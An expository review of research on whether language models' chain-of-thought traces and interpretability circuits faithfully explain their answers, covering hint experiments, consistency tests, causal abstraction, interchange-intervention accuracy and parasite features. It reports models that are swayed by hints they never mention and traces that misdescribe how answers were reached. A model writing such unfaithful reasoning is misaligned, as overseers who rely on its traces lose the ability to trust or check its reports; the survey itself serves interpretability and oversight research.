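*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) combines a causal test with a requirement that the text be consistent. An output is stance-consistent if its reasoning, any explanation and its answer all support the same option, or if the model openly identifies what was wrong with an earlier part before switching to a different option. Reasoning has causal influence if inserting different reasoning changes the option the model goes on to support, either in the rest of its trace or in its answer.

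The original output is o, the output after the insertion is o′, consistency is χ and influence is κ. A model is faithful on a question only if χ(o) = χ(o′) = κ(o, o′) = 1.

Han and colleagues built 7,186 test items from seven tasks, including code, mathematics and legal decisions. For each item, OpenAI's o3 model wrote plausible but flawed reasoning towards a particular wrong answer, and the researchers placed it at the start of the tested model's own trace. They counted only cases where the flawed reasoning opposed the model's original position. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, such as continuing the flawed reasoning and then giving the right answer without comment.

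Scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, they ranged from 24.2% for code to 70.2% for legal decisions. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the score, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers in the right format, whether or not the reasoning leads to them.

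If a trace points to one answer and the model gives another without explanation, that is good evidence that the trace has left something out, so checking for consistency helps test descriptive faithfulness. But a consistent trace can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the suggested answer of 4, yet its written steps led to 4 without contradiction.

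The influence requirement is met if the reasoning changes and the answer does not, so it does not require the answer to depend on the trace. A model that openly points out the planted flaw and returns to its original view fails the requirement, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position, even though it may have described exactly what it did. The figure of 49.7% therefore measures how models handle misleading reasoning that someone else wrote, and is a poor estimate of how often their ordinary traces mislead. Han and colleagues themselves call their measure a behavioural proxy.

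Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for faithfulness in the network's internal concepts. They had each model answer a question directly and then answer it again after writing a trace. In both runs they applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, at the position where the model answers. They then removed the features active in both runs from the direct run, and measured how much less likely the original answer became:

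Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | activations without the shared features)

Wang and colleagues tested five models on four datasets. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost none. But the overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the effect, Δp. When activation similarity was above the median, Δp was above its median 54% of the time, against about 50% by chance. In case studies, the researchers also found concepts that had a large effect on the answer but that the model never mentioned in its trace.

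The main measurement cannot show that a trace caused an answer, since it removes features from a run that has no trace. It shows that the direct answer relies on features that are also active when the model answers after reasoning. This could be true even if the model ignored its trace and computed the answer the same way both times. Removing an equal number of the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect, so the shared features may matter largely because they are strongly active. The finding about unmentioned concepts is more relevant to descriptive faithfulness, but it relies on automatically generated feature labels.

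### The argument that chain of thought is not explainability

Barez and colleagues draw on much of this evidence to argue against treating traces as explanations. Their argument has five premises:

1. An explanation of an output should give an account of why and how the model produced it. It is faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation, capturing the important factors and how they relate.
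2. A trace does this only if it meets four conditions. Each step must matter to the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion must depend on the reasoning (causal dependence), the trace must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and the steps must follow proper standards of reasoning (soundness).
3. Traces often fail these conditions. Models leave out hints that changed their answers, correct written errors without saying so, and use shortcuts that they do not report.
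4. These failures are likely to persist, because transformers process information along many paths in parallel and a written trace can follow only one line of reasoning at a time.
5. Readers often cannot detect the failures, since a trace can be coherent and persuasive even when the model used a different method.

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace is not enough to explain an answer unless researchers verify it in some other way. They found that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on traces as accounts of what the model had computed. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

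This conclusion is more modest than the paper's title. The addition case alone makes a good argument for it, because an ordinary reader would have no reason to doubt that the model had carried the 1. Some of the supporting premises are weaker. Soundness is a strange condition for faithfulness, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is a better explanation than one that tidies it up. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reason incorrectly and call soundness "not a strict requirement", but they still list it among the jointly necessary conditions.

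Barez and colleagues also conclude more from the hint experiments than the evidence supports. They count an unmentioned hint as a failure of causal relevance and causal dependence as well as completeness. But the experiments did not alter the trace, so they can't show that the answer was independent of it. The argument from parallel processing is also incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not record every internal computation, so having many parallel paths is a problem only if the trace omits a critical one.

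Zaman and Srivastava's reply focuses on the hints. They reproduced the usual result with prompts such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". When a hint changed the answer of one of their three small models, a judge model found no mention of the hint in the trace at least 80% of the time. They then measured how much of the hint's effect went through the trace.

Let x be the question, and x_h the question with the hint. Let c and c_h be the traces that the model writes for each, and let p_h be the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The two effects, averaged over questions, are:

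Direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

Indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the trace the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out but supplying the trace the model wrote after seeing it. If the hinted answer becomes more likely in the second case, the trace must be carrying the hint's influence, even if the word "professor" never appears in it.

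With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it exceeded the direct effect on two of the three sets. When the prompt's metadata contained the answer instead, most of the effect was direct, which fits the idea that the model took the answer and rationalised it afterwards. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, traces written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

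The judge was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the traces counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. One was the unlearning test, and in the other they replaced the trace with an ellipsis. They do not report the same check for the indirect effects.

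They also argue that models often omit hints because a trace is a compressed summary. They sampled many traces for each question. For the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it approached 90% in Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% in the other two small models. This is weaker support, because a mention of the hint in one trace doesn't help someone who reads only another.

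The indirect effects show that a trace can help cause an answer without mentioning everything that led to it. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought "causal" if its steps correspond to activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer, and they regard such a chain as partly transparent even if it is incomplete. Most of Qwen3-4B's steps in the lookup problems seem to fit this description. The remaining disagreement is about whether a trace that omits an important cause can still explain the answer.

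Whether a reasoning trace explains a model's answer depends on the what-if question being asked. Suppose a hint citing a professor changes a model's answer from B to C, and the model writes an argument for C without mentioning the professor. The trace may well show correctly what the model would have answered if it had written a different argument. But it will mislead someone who asks what the model would have answered without the hint, because nothing in the argument suggests B. Researchers know the answer would have been B because they ran the model without the hint.

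*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses such predictions. Researchers change the factors that the model presented as decisive in its trace, and check whether the answer changes as the trace implies. This would catch a trace that cites irrelevant factors, but not one that omits the professor, because researchers would vary only the factors the model mentioned.

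## When a circuit explains the answer

An explanation that cites a circuit can also leave out an important cause. It picks out a small part of the network and implies that the rest makes no difference to the behaviour in question. Researchers usually check this by isolating the circuit. They ablate everything outside it, for example by setting each outside component to its average activation, and compare the circuit's answers with the full model's. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

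Circuit error = (inputs on which circuit and model give different answers) / (all inputs tested)

### What matching outputs leave open

A circuit can have a low error and still fail to explain the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits for the task in which GPT-2 Small must continue a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Researchers had worked out one circuit by hand and found others with automated methods. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of the prompts it got wrong.

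An overall figure can hide this difference. Suppose a model answers 95% of prompts correctly, and a circuit agrees with it on 99% of those prompts but only 15% of the rest. The circuit error is then only about 5%. The circuit might help explain why the model correctly answered "Mary" rather than "John", but it usually wouldn't help explain why the model wrongly answered "John".

The missing causes were in the part of the network the circuit excluded. When the researchers restored some of the omitted attention heads, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random components of matched size had a smaller effect.

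Even a circuit error of zero would not show that the circuit works the way an explanation describes, because different procedures can give the same outputs. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and we can't tell which from correct sums alone.

An intervention can show which intermediate sum a network computes when it adds three numbers. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the network outputs 9. On 4, 5 and 6, the first two numbers sum to 9 and the last two sum to 11. If a hidden activation stores the sum of the first two numbers, copying it from the second run into the first should change the output to 9 + 5 = 14. If it stores the sum of the last two, the output should be 1 + 11 = 12.

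### Causal abstraction, step by step

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general four-part theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a network's internal steps.

1. The high-level model, H, is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. For the Dallas prompt, the variables could be the city, the state and the answer. One rule would give the state for each city, and another would give the capital for each state.
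2. Each high-level variable corresponds to a group of variables in the network, L, such as the activations of certain units. No unit belongs to two groups, and some units may belong to none.
3. For each group, a function says which activations count as which high-level value. One pattern might count as Texas and another as California, while many patterns count as nothing at all. Together, these functions form the alignment map, τ.
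4. Network and simple model must agree under matched interventions. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) its translation into an intervention on H. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every i that has a translation,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and translating the outcome into high-level terms must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simple model. The equation covers every high-level variable, so the intermediate values must agree as well as the answer.

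Researchers mostly test the equation with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the simple model is used to predict the result. They patch one group's activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, then do the same with the corresponding variable's value in the simple model.

Researchers can run the network and the simple model on the same input, then label the network's activations with the value the simple model computes, so they don't have to decide beforehand which activations count as "Texas". If two inputs produce identical activations in a group of units but different values in the simple model, the alignment has already failed. Activations that no input produces get no value, so the method doesn't interpret arbitrary settings of the units.

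Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these experiments in which the two outputs agree. If the source is always the same as the base, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA is just ordinary agreement between outputs. IIA is a stricter test when the source differs from the base. The Stanford researchers report that a network can perform a task perfectly and still have an imperfect IIA.

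### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The example is easier to follow with four binary inputs, x₁ to x₄, and one output.

The simple model has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for x₃ and x₄. The model outputs "match" if B₁ = B₂ and "mismatch" if not.

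The network contains no such variables. It has two hidden layers, and it uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second is

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

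An output of 0 counts as "match", and any output above 0 counts as "mismatch". The alignment maps h₁ and h₂ together to B₁, which is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if they differ. It maps h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the simple model.

With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the base input, the first pair is unequal and the second is equal, so the simple model outputs "mismatch". In the network, h₁ = 1 and the other three units are 0. This makes k₁ and k₃ equal to 1, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which also means "mismatch".

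When the source is (0, 0, 0, 0), h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Copying them into the base run leaves all four units at 0, so the output falls to 0 and the network answers "match". In the simple model, the same experiment changes B₁ from 0 to 1. B₂ was already 1, so the simple model also switches to "match".

That is one experiment, but we can check all of them here because the later layers use only the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. With binary inputs, each sum is 0 for an equal pair and 1 for an unequal pair, so there are only four cases to check.

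| h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Output y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Simple model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | match | 1, 1 | match |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | mismatch | 0, 1 | mismatch |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | mismatch | 1, 0 | mismatch |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | match | 0, 0 | match |

Every interchange intervention on either pair of hidden units leads to one of these rows, so the IIA is exactly 1. We can therefore say that the network answered "mismatch" because the first pair was unequal and the second was equal, and that it would have answered "match" if its comparison of the first pair had come out equal.

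The simple model leaves out the second hidden layer, merges h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and merges the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment consists of these three kinds of operation.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they could not see the simple procedure in its weights. They found it only after using distributed alignment search to learn a rotation of the hidden layer, in which the relevant variables were directions across many units. However, the more freedom researchers have in redescribing the activations, the less evidence a good fit provides that the explanation is correct.

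### A simple model that fails

Merging values is safe only if the network makes no use of the difference between them. Another of Geiger and colleagues' examples shows what can go wrong. This network outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂)

For the input (5, 3), y₁ is 2 and y₂ is 0, so the output is ½(2 + 0 + 5 + 3) = 5. Geiger and colleagues simplify the network to a model that first determines which number is larger and then outputs that number. The model's intermediate variable records only which number is larger and corresponds to y₁ and y₂ together.

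On ordinary runs, the simple model always gives the right output, and its intermediate variable can always be read from the hidden units. Geiger and colleagues present the simple model as an abstraction of the network, but it doesn't meet their definition. With (5, 3) as the base input and (2, 7) as the source, the source run gives y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 5. Copying these values into the base run makes the network output ½(0 + 5 + 5 + 3) = 6.5. In the simple model, the same intervention changes the intermediate variable to "the second number is larger", so the model outputs 3.

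The network's hidden units encode the size of the difference, which affects the output. A model with the difference as its intermediate variable would correctly predict 6.5. Saying that the network "works out which number is larger and then picks it" describes what the network achieves but misstates how it does so.

### When the fit is only approximate

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, and it is rare in large models. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), interpretability research on these models aims in practice for approximate causal abstraction. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, researchers choose a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the scores. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores each experiment 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, then takes the average.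 Other researchers use the largest disagreement instead, so that one serious failure is enough to count against an explanation.

The choice of interventions can change an explanation's IIA, which may be 1 on one set of inputs and lower on another. The pair-comparing network makes no mistakes on binary inputs, but it fails on (1000, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs are unequal, so the simple model's output is "match". The network's output is 999 − 0.99 × 1001 = 8.01, which means "mismatch". The network makes this mistake whenever both pairs are unequal and one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's.

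A middling IIA may not be evidence of anything. Suppose researchers test the simple model on binary inputs but patch units that have no effect on the output. The network's answer then never changes. The simple model predicts a change only when the first pair is equal in one input and unequal in the other, which happens half the time if the inputs are random, so the researchers would get an IIA of 50%. They need to compare the score with this baseline, or count only the experiments in which the simple model predicts a new answer.

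If the IIA is 90%, well above its baseline, the simple model should predict about nine in ten of the outputs in further experiments chosen the same way. This doesn't show that the network uses the simple procedure 90% of the time, or that the procedure explains any particular answer. The failures might all involve the same few inputs, so when we explain why a model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", the interventions on the Dallas prompt matter more than an average over many cities. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that the right measure depends on the situation, and that some safety questions may require a perfect fit on a certain range of inputs.

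When a network fails, we also have to decide which simple model of it to keep. Imagine a network that compares pairs correctly except for one unequal pair, which produces the hidden state that normally goes with equal pairs and so leads to a wrong answer. We could write the exception into the simple model, which would then fit exactly, or we could keep the original model and say that the network treated this pair as equal. A measure of fit alone would always favour the first option, but the second seems to explain the error better, since it connects the wrong answer to what the hidden state does everywhere else.

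### How well the measures detect wrong explanations

To test whether IIA and its rivals work, researchers need systems whose correct explanation they already know. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues assembled ten, including a gas of simulated particles described by a gas law, a population of predators and prey, a logic circuit, an early microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote the correct high-level model and alignment map by hand, then deliberately broke the explanation in several ways.

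They tried more than thirty measures. Some compare only ordinary outputs, while others compare how outputs respond to inputs, the information in the internal states, or, like IIA, the effects of interventions. The researchers wanted a measure to give a correct explanation a normalised error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15. The causal measures separated correct explanations from broken ones most reliably and applied to the widest range of systems.

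The researchers also ran six smaller experiments, each built around one subtle flaw. They computed every measure 100 times on both the correct and the flawed explanation, then tested whether the scores differed significantly. IIA detected the flaw in only two of the six.

One weakness of IIA is that it checks only the final output. In the Dallas case, suppose researchers replace the activations for "Dallas" with those for "Oakland", and the model answers "Sacramento". IIA would count this as a success for the explanation that the model goes from city to state to capital. But the model might have gone directly from Oakland to Sacramento while its state features still indicated Texas. Méloux and colleagues conclude that even a perfect IIA score does not establish causal abstraction in the general sense.

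They propose a measure called causal abstraction error (CAE). It averages the distance, D, between the simple model's values and the translated values of the network, and it can include intermediate variables:

CAE = average over interventions of D(H after ω(i), τ(L after i))

CAE also tests the parts of the system that the explanation excludes. It sometimes overwrites them with random values, and the error rises if the translated result changes. The full CAE detected all six flaws, but a version without this step missed two. One of the two was a hidden common cause, for which the error was near zero without the step and near one with it.

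In most of the systems, 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct explanation from a broken one, but rarer failures take more interventions to find. If an explanation is wrong for a share p of interventions, the chance of missing every failure in n random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, 30 trials would miss every failure 74% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one would take about 300. Méloux and colleagues confirmed the pattern with transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The wrong explanation they tested failed only when the smallest number came first, and the number of interventions needed to detect this grew in proportion to the length of the list.

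These results are good evidence against relying on IIA alone, but weaker evidence for CAE. The researchers designed the six flaws to be invisible in ordinary behaviour or to appear only under particular interventions, so measures of ordinary behaviour could be expected to miss them. Only two of the ten main systems, the logic circuit and a model of gene regulation, had any excluded variables, so the extra test made no difference in the other eight. None of the systems was a language model trained on text. CAE also takes the alignment map as given, so a map contrived to fit could still pass.

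Researchers also have to make a judgement that the formula doesn't cover when they test the excluded parts. In the pair-comparing network, the second hidden layer has no counterpart in the simple model, yet overwriting it with random values would change the answer. The simple model is still an exact abstraction, because that layer only passes on the effect of the first. Researchers have to treat the layer as an internal link rather than an irrelevant part, or they will reject a correct explanation. In a language model, it may be hard to tell which components are links and which are irrelevant.

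Random values can also cause problems, because they can push the network into unnatural states and activate dormant pathways. Méloux and colleagues saw a mild form of this in an experiment involving states that the system never normally reaches. Overwriting the excluded variables sometimes raised the correct explanation's error, making it harder to distinguish from the flawed one. For language models, activations copied from other prompts would probably be a fairer test than random noise, though they can also form unnatural combinations.

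### Are computational explanations causal?

Geiger and colleagues say the basic aim of explainable AI is to explain why a model makes its predictions, and they treat causal explanation as the standard for many purposes. A stronger philosophical view holds that a system carries out a procedure only if a causal model of the procedure is an abstraction of the system, perhaps after redescribing its variables. On that view, explaining an answer by a computation means explaining it by its causes, described at a higher level.

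This gives claims about circuits a definite meaning. Read as a claim about abstraction, "the model works out the state and then finds its capital" implies that some activations play the role of the state, and that swapping them will change the answer in a predictable way. Otherwise, it could be little more than a story that fits the answers. The condition is only necessary, so there may be further requirements, such as limits on the redescription.

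Some philosophers deny that every computational explanation is causal. The pair-comparing task offers a simple illustration of why. Suppose we ask why a network needs a hidden layer to tell whether x₁ and x₂ are equal, rather than applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the inputs. Let the sum be s(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and suppose it is positive for equal pairs and negative for unequal ones. Whatever the weights,

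s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, so no such weights exist. This explains why the network needs something more, but the explanation is algebraic, and no intervention on a network could change the result.

The objection shows that not all computational explanation is causal, but it is weaker when we want to explain a particular answer. The algebra applies equally whether the network outputs "match" or "mismatch", so it cannot explain why the network gave one answer rather than the other, while the state of the hidden units can.

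## Why several explanations can pass the same causal test

Researchers who test a circuit or a simple causal model usually start with one candidate and check whether it fits. A good fit identifies the correct explanation only if no rival fits equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rivals in networks small enough that they could list the candidates. They borrowed a term from statistics and called an explanation identifiable if it was the only one that met the criteria.

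They used two common methods. In the circuit-first method, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its neurons compute. In the algorithm-first method, researchers write down a procedure, then look for neurons that carry out its steps.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 with a circuit error of zero. They tried to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. To do this, they split each neuron's activations into a low range, counted as 0, and a high range, counted as 1, and required each neuron's value to follow from the values of the neurons feeding it. The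 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

In the algorithm-first approach, the researchers took two procedures that build XOR from simpler gates and tried to match the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. Both procedures had mappings with a perfect interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. There were 159 of these in total, not counting any that a more inclusive mapping already covered.

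Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches with other gates and random starting weights. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first route. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search included only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

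By contrast, the number of explanations fell when networks with three neurons per layer were trained on more gates at once, up to four. Beyond four gates, there was no clear change. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently.

Language models are far wider than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't extrapolate the two trends to them. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour.

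### Two readings of the same neurons

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same method but name different procedures, or place the same procedure in different parts of the network. This definition includes some harmless cases. If a network passes a value unchanged from one layer to the next, researchers can patch it in either layer and get a perfect score both times. Two circuits can also each be sufficient to compute XOR. The claims that each is sufficient conflict only if someone adds that each circuit is the only way the network computes the answer.

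Having several explanations is harmless if they describe the same structure in different ways and so predict the same result for every intervention. They conflict if they give incompatible accounts of an intermediate step, so that some intervention would show at least one of them to be wrong.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and many of these do conflict. The circuit has two neurons, P and Q, in its second hidden layer. Each neuron activates at one of three levels, depending on whether neither, one or both of the inputs are 1. A logic gate allows only two values, so an interpreter must group two of the levels together, and can do this in more than one way. The table shows two of the resulting interpretations.

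| | Neither input is 1 | Exactly one is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P on reading A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q on reading A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P on reading B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q on reading B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under reading A, the output is the opposite of P, and Q makes no difference. Under reading B, the output equals Q, and P makes no difference. Both readings predict the correct output on every ordinary run. But suppose we copy P's activation from a run where neither input is 1 into a run where exactly one is. Reading A predicts that the output will change from 1 to 0, while reading B predicts no change.

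The circuit-first criteria allow both readings because they cover only the combinations of values that arise on ordinary inputs, which excludes this experiment. The 24 interpretations fall into six groups of four. The four in each group assign every neuron the same values on ordinary inputs and differ only on combinations that researchers would have to create by patching.

Some of this conflict comes from forcing three levels of activation into two values. If an explanation had P and Q both record how many inputs are 1, there would be no need to choose between the readings. Patching tests also exclude many candidates. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had a valid mapping in this network. The experiments therefore show that some explanations really conflict while others differ but are compatible, though we can't tell from the totals how much there is of each.

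### Any network, any algorithm

In these searches, the researchers matched variables to whole neurons. In language models, researchers usually let the alignment map recombine neurons first. The definition of causal abstraction allows this recombination to be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it is reversible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm can reach from real inputs, as interchange interventions do. It rests on five assumptions:

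1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some activation would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the alignment map work as a lookup table. Because the activation identifies the input, the map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm and assign it to part of the redescribed activation. When researchers swap that part, the map must convert the result back into activations. The third assumption guarantees that some activations produce the output the algorithm predicts.

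An algorithm could find a city's position in an alphabetical list of cities, then look up the capital that goes with that position. It would answer "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland. Under the theorem's assumptions, a network that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin also implements this algorithm. The two accounts conflict because they give different intermediate steps.

The theorem can fail without these assumptions. If a layer had the same activation for Dallas and Oakland, no map could assign them different values. If no activation in a layer led to "Sacramento", no patch there could produce it. And if the network gave wrong answers, it would disagree with the algorithm even without an intervention.

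Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some models can't make every token the most likely one, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers could learn one from limited data.

The researchers tested whether such maps could be learned, using Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was again to continue a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. Of the four model sizes they tested, only the two largest ever learned the task.

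An untrained model has no learned procedure for choosing the name, so the alignment map must have supplied that procedure. Untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, but they can still score highly because interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is measured on runs in which researchers intervene. The map can make those runs produce the right name even if the model would get it wrong without intervention. A perfect score therefore can't show that the algorithm explains the model's own answers.

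Sutter and colleagues also tested small networks that compare two pairs of inputs. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the third layer for two algorithms, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network holds a variable would therefore depend on which kind of map they used.

These two algorithms are compatible, however. One compares each pair separately and then compares the results. The other describes the same procedure but leaves out the separate comparison of the second pair. The evidence that explanations can conflict comes from the theorem and the untrained models.

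### Parasite features

This theorem doesn't apply when researchers use only linear maps, but that restriction doesn't exclude every false explanation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can link two things that are causally unrelated in the network.

In one thought experiment, a language model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The verb depends on a quantity n, which is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −0.5. We then add a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but no later part of the model uses it.

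We now patch along the direction that combines the new neuron and n equally, from a run with "the woman" into a run with "the man". The gender values differ by 2, and the patch adds half of this difference to n, which rises from −0.5 to 0.5. The model then writes "are" after "the man", so it appears to use the subject's gender to choose the verb.

This resembles the copying network discussed earlier, in which a difference in a disconnected value caused the patch to activate a dormant one. But here the model normally uses n to choose the verb, so researchers would not catch the error by looking for dormant pathways.

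Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a combination of two causally unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can make such a feature pass the causal test if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and each group is compact enough. Under stricter conditions, they prove a similar result for rotations, which distributed alignment search normally uses.

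Parasite features were also found in real models. In Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation let researchers use the subject's gender to control whether the verb was singular or plural, even in new sentences. This example is unlikely to mislead anyone, because the model doesn't use gender to determine verb number without the intervention.

The addition example is more worrying because a model could plausibly carry a 1 when adding. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model had a carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations did not reliably produce this effect, but the more flexible map did.

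In the two-dimensional plane identified using the map, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For the grammatical number of a subject, which the model does use to choose a verb, a single direction could both distinguish singular from plural and change the verb. Removing the plane left the model's accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes.

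Other components might have taken over, so that small drop is not decisive. A stronger reason to doubt that the model carries is that the researchers were also able to use the same carry distinction to change answers by amounts other than ten. If the same method can be used to find a "carry" that adds some other number, finding one that adds ten is poor evidence of carrying. The model might still represent a carry in some other way.

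Parasite features are a different problem from having too many explanations. Even if only one alignment passed the test, it could still be parasitic.

### When a new description changes nothing

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives conditions under which having several descriptions is harmless. It considers variables that a network stores in blocks, or groups of coordinates. For example, two networks might each use a block of three numbers to represent which state a city is in, but use different coordinates within the block.

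Reversible changes within each block, followed by a rearrangement of the coordinates, provably preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks, as long as researchers update their record of which coordinates hold which variable. Any other change breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when a change mixes blocks. It uses the pair-comparing task from the previous section, where B₁ and B₂ are each 1 if the two items in its pair are equal, and the simple model answers "match" if B₁ = B₂.

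A different circuit could compute D₁, which equals B₁, and D₂, which is 1 if the whole answer is "match". It computes D₂ directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. We can translate this circuit into the simple model without losing information, because B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ = D₂.

But the circuits differ in their intermediate steps. Changing only B₁ in the simple model changes the answer, while changing only D₁ in the other circuit does not, because the output depends only on D₂. To imitate setting B₁ to 0, we would have to set D₁ to 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it is 1 when the second pair is unequal. Because B₂ depends on both D₁ and D₂, the translation mixes the blocks, and Zaghw and colleagues' guarantee does not apply.

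They tested their idea on small networks trained to compress and reconstruct artificial data. They edited one block in a reference network and transferred the edit to four others trained independently on the same data. The results were nearly correct, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference network. They excluded six more networks that had reconstructed the data too poorly.

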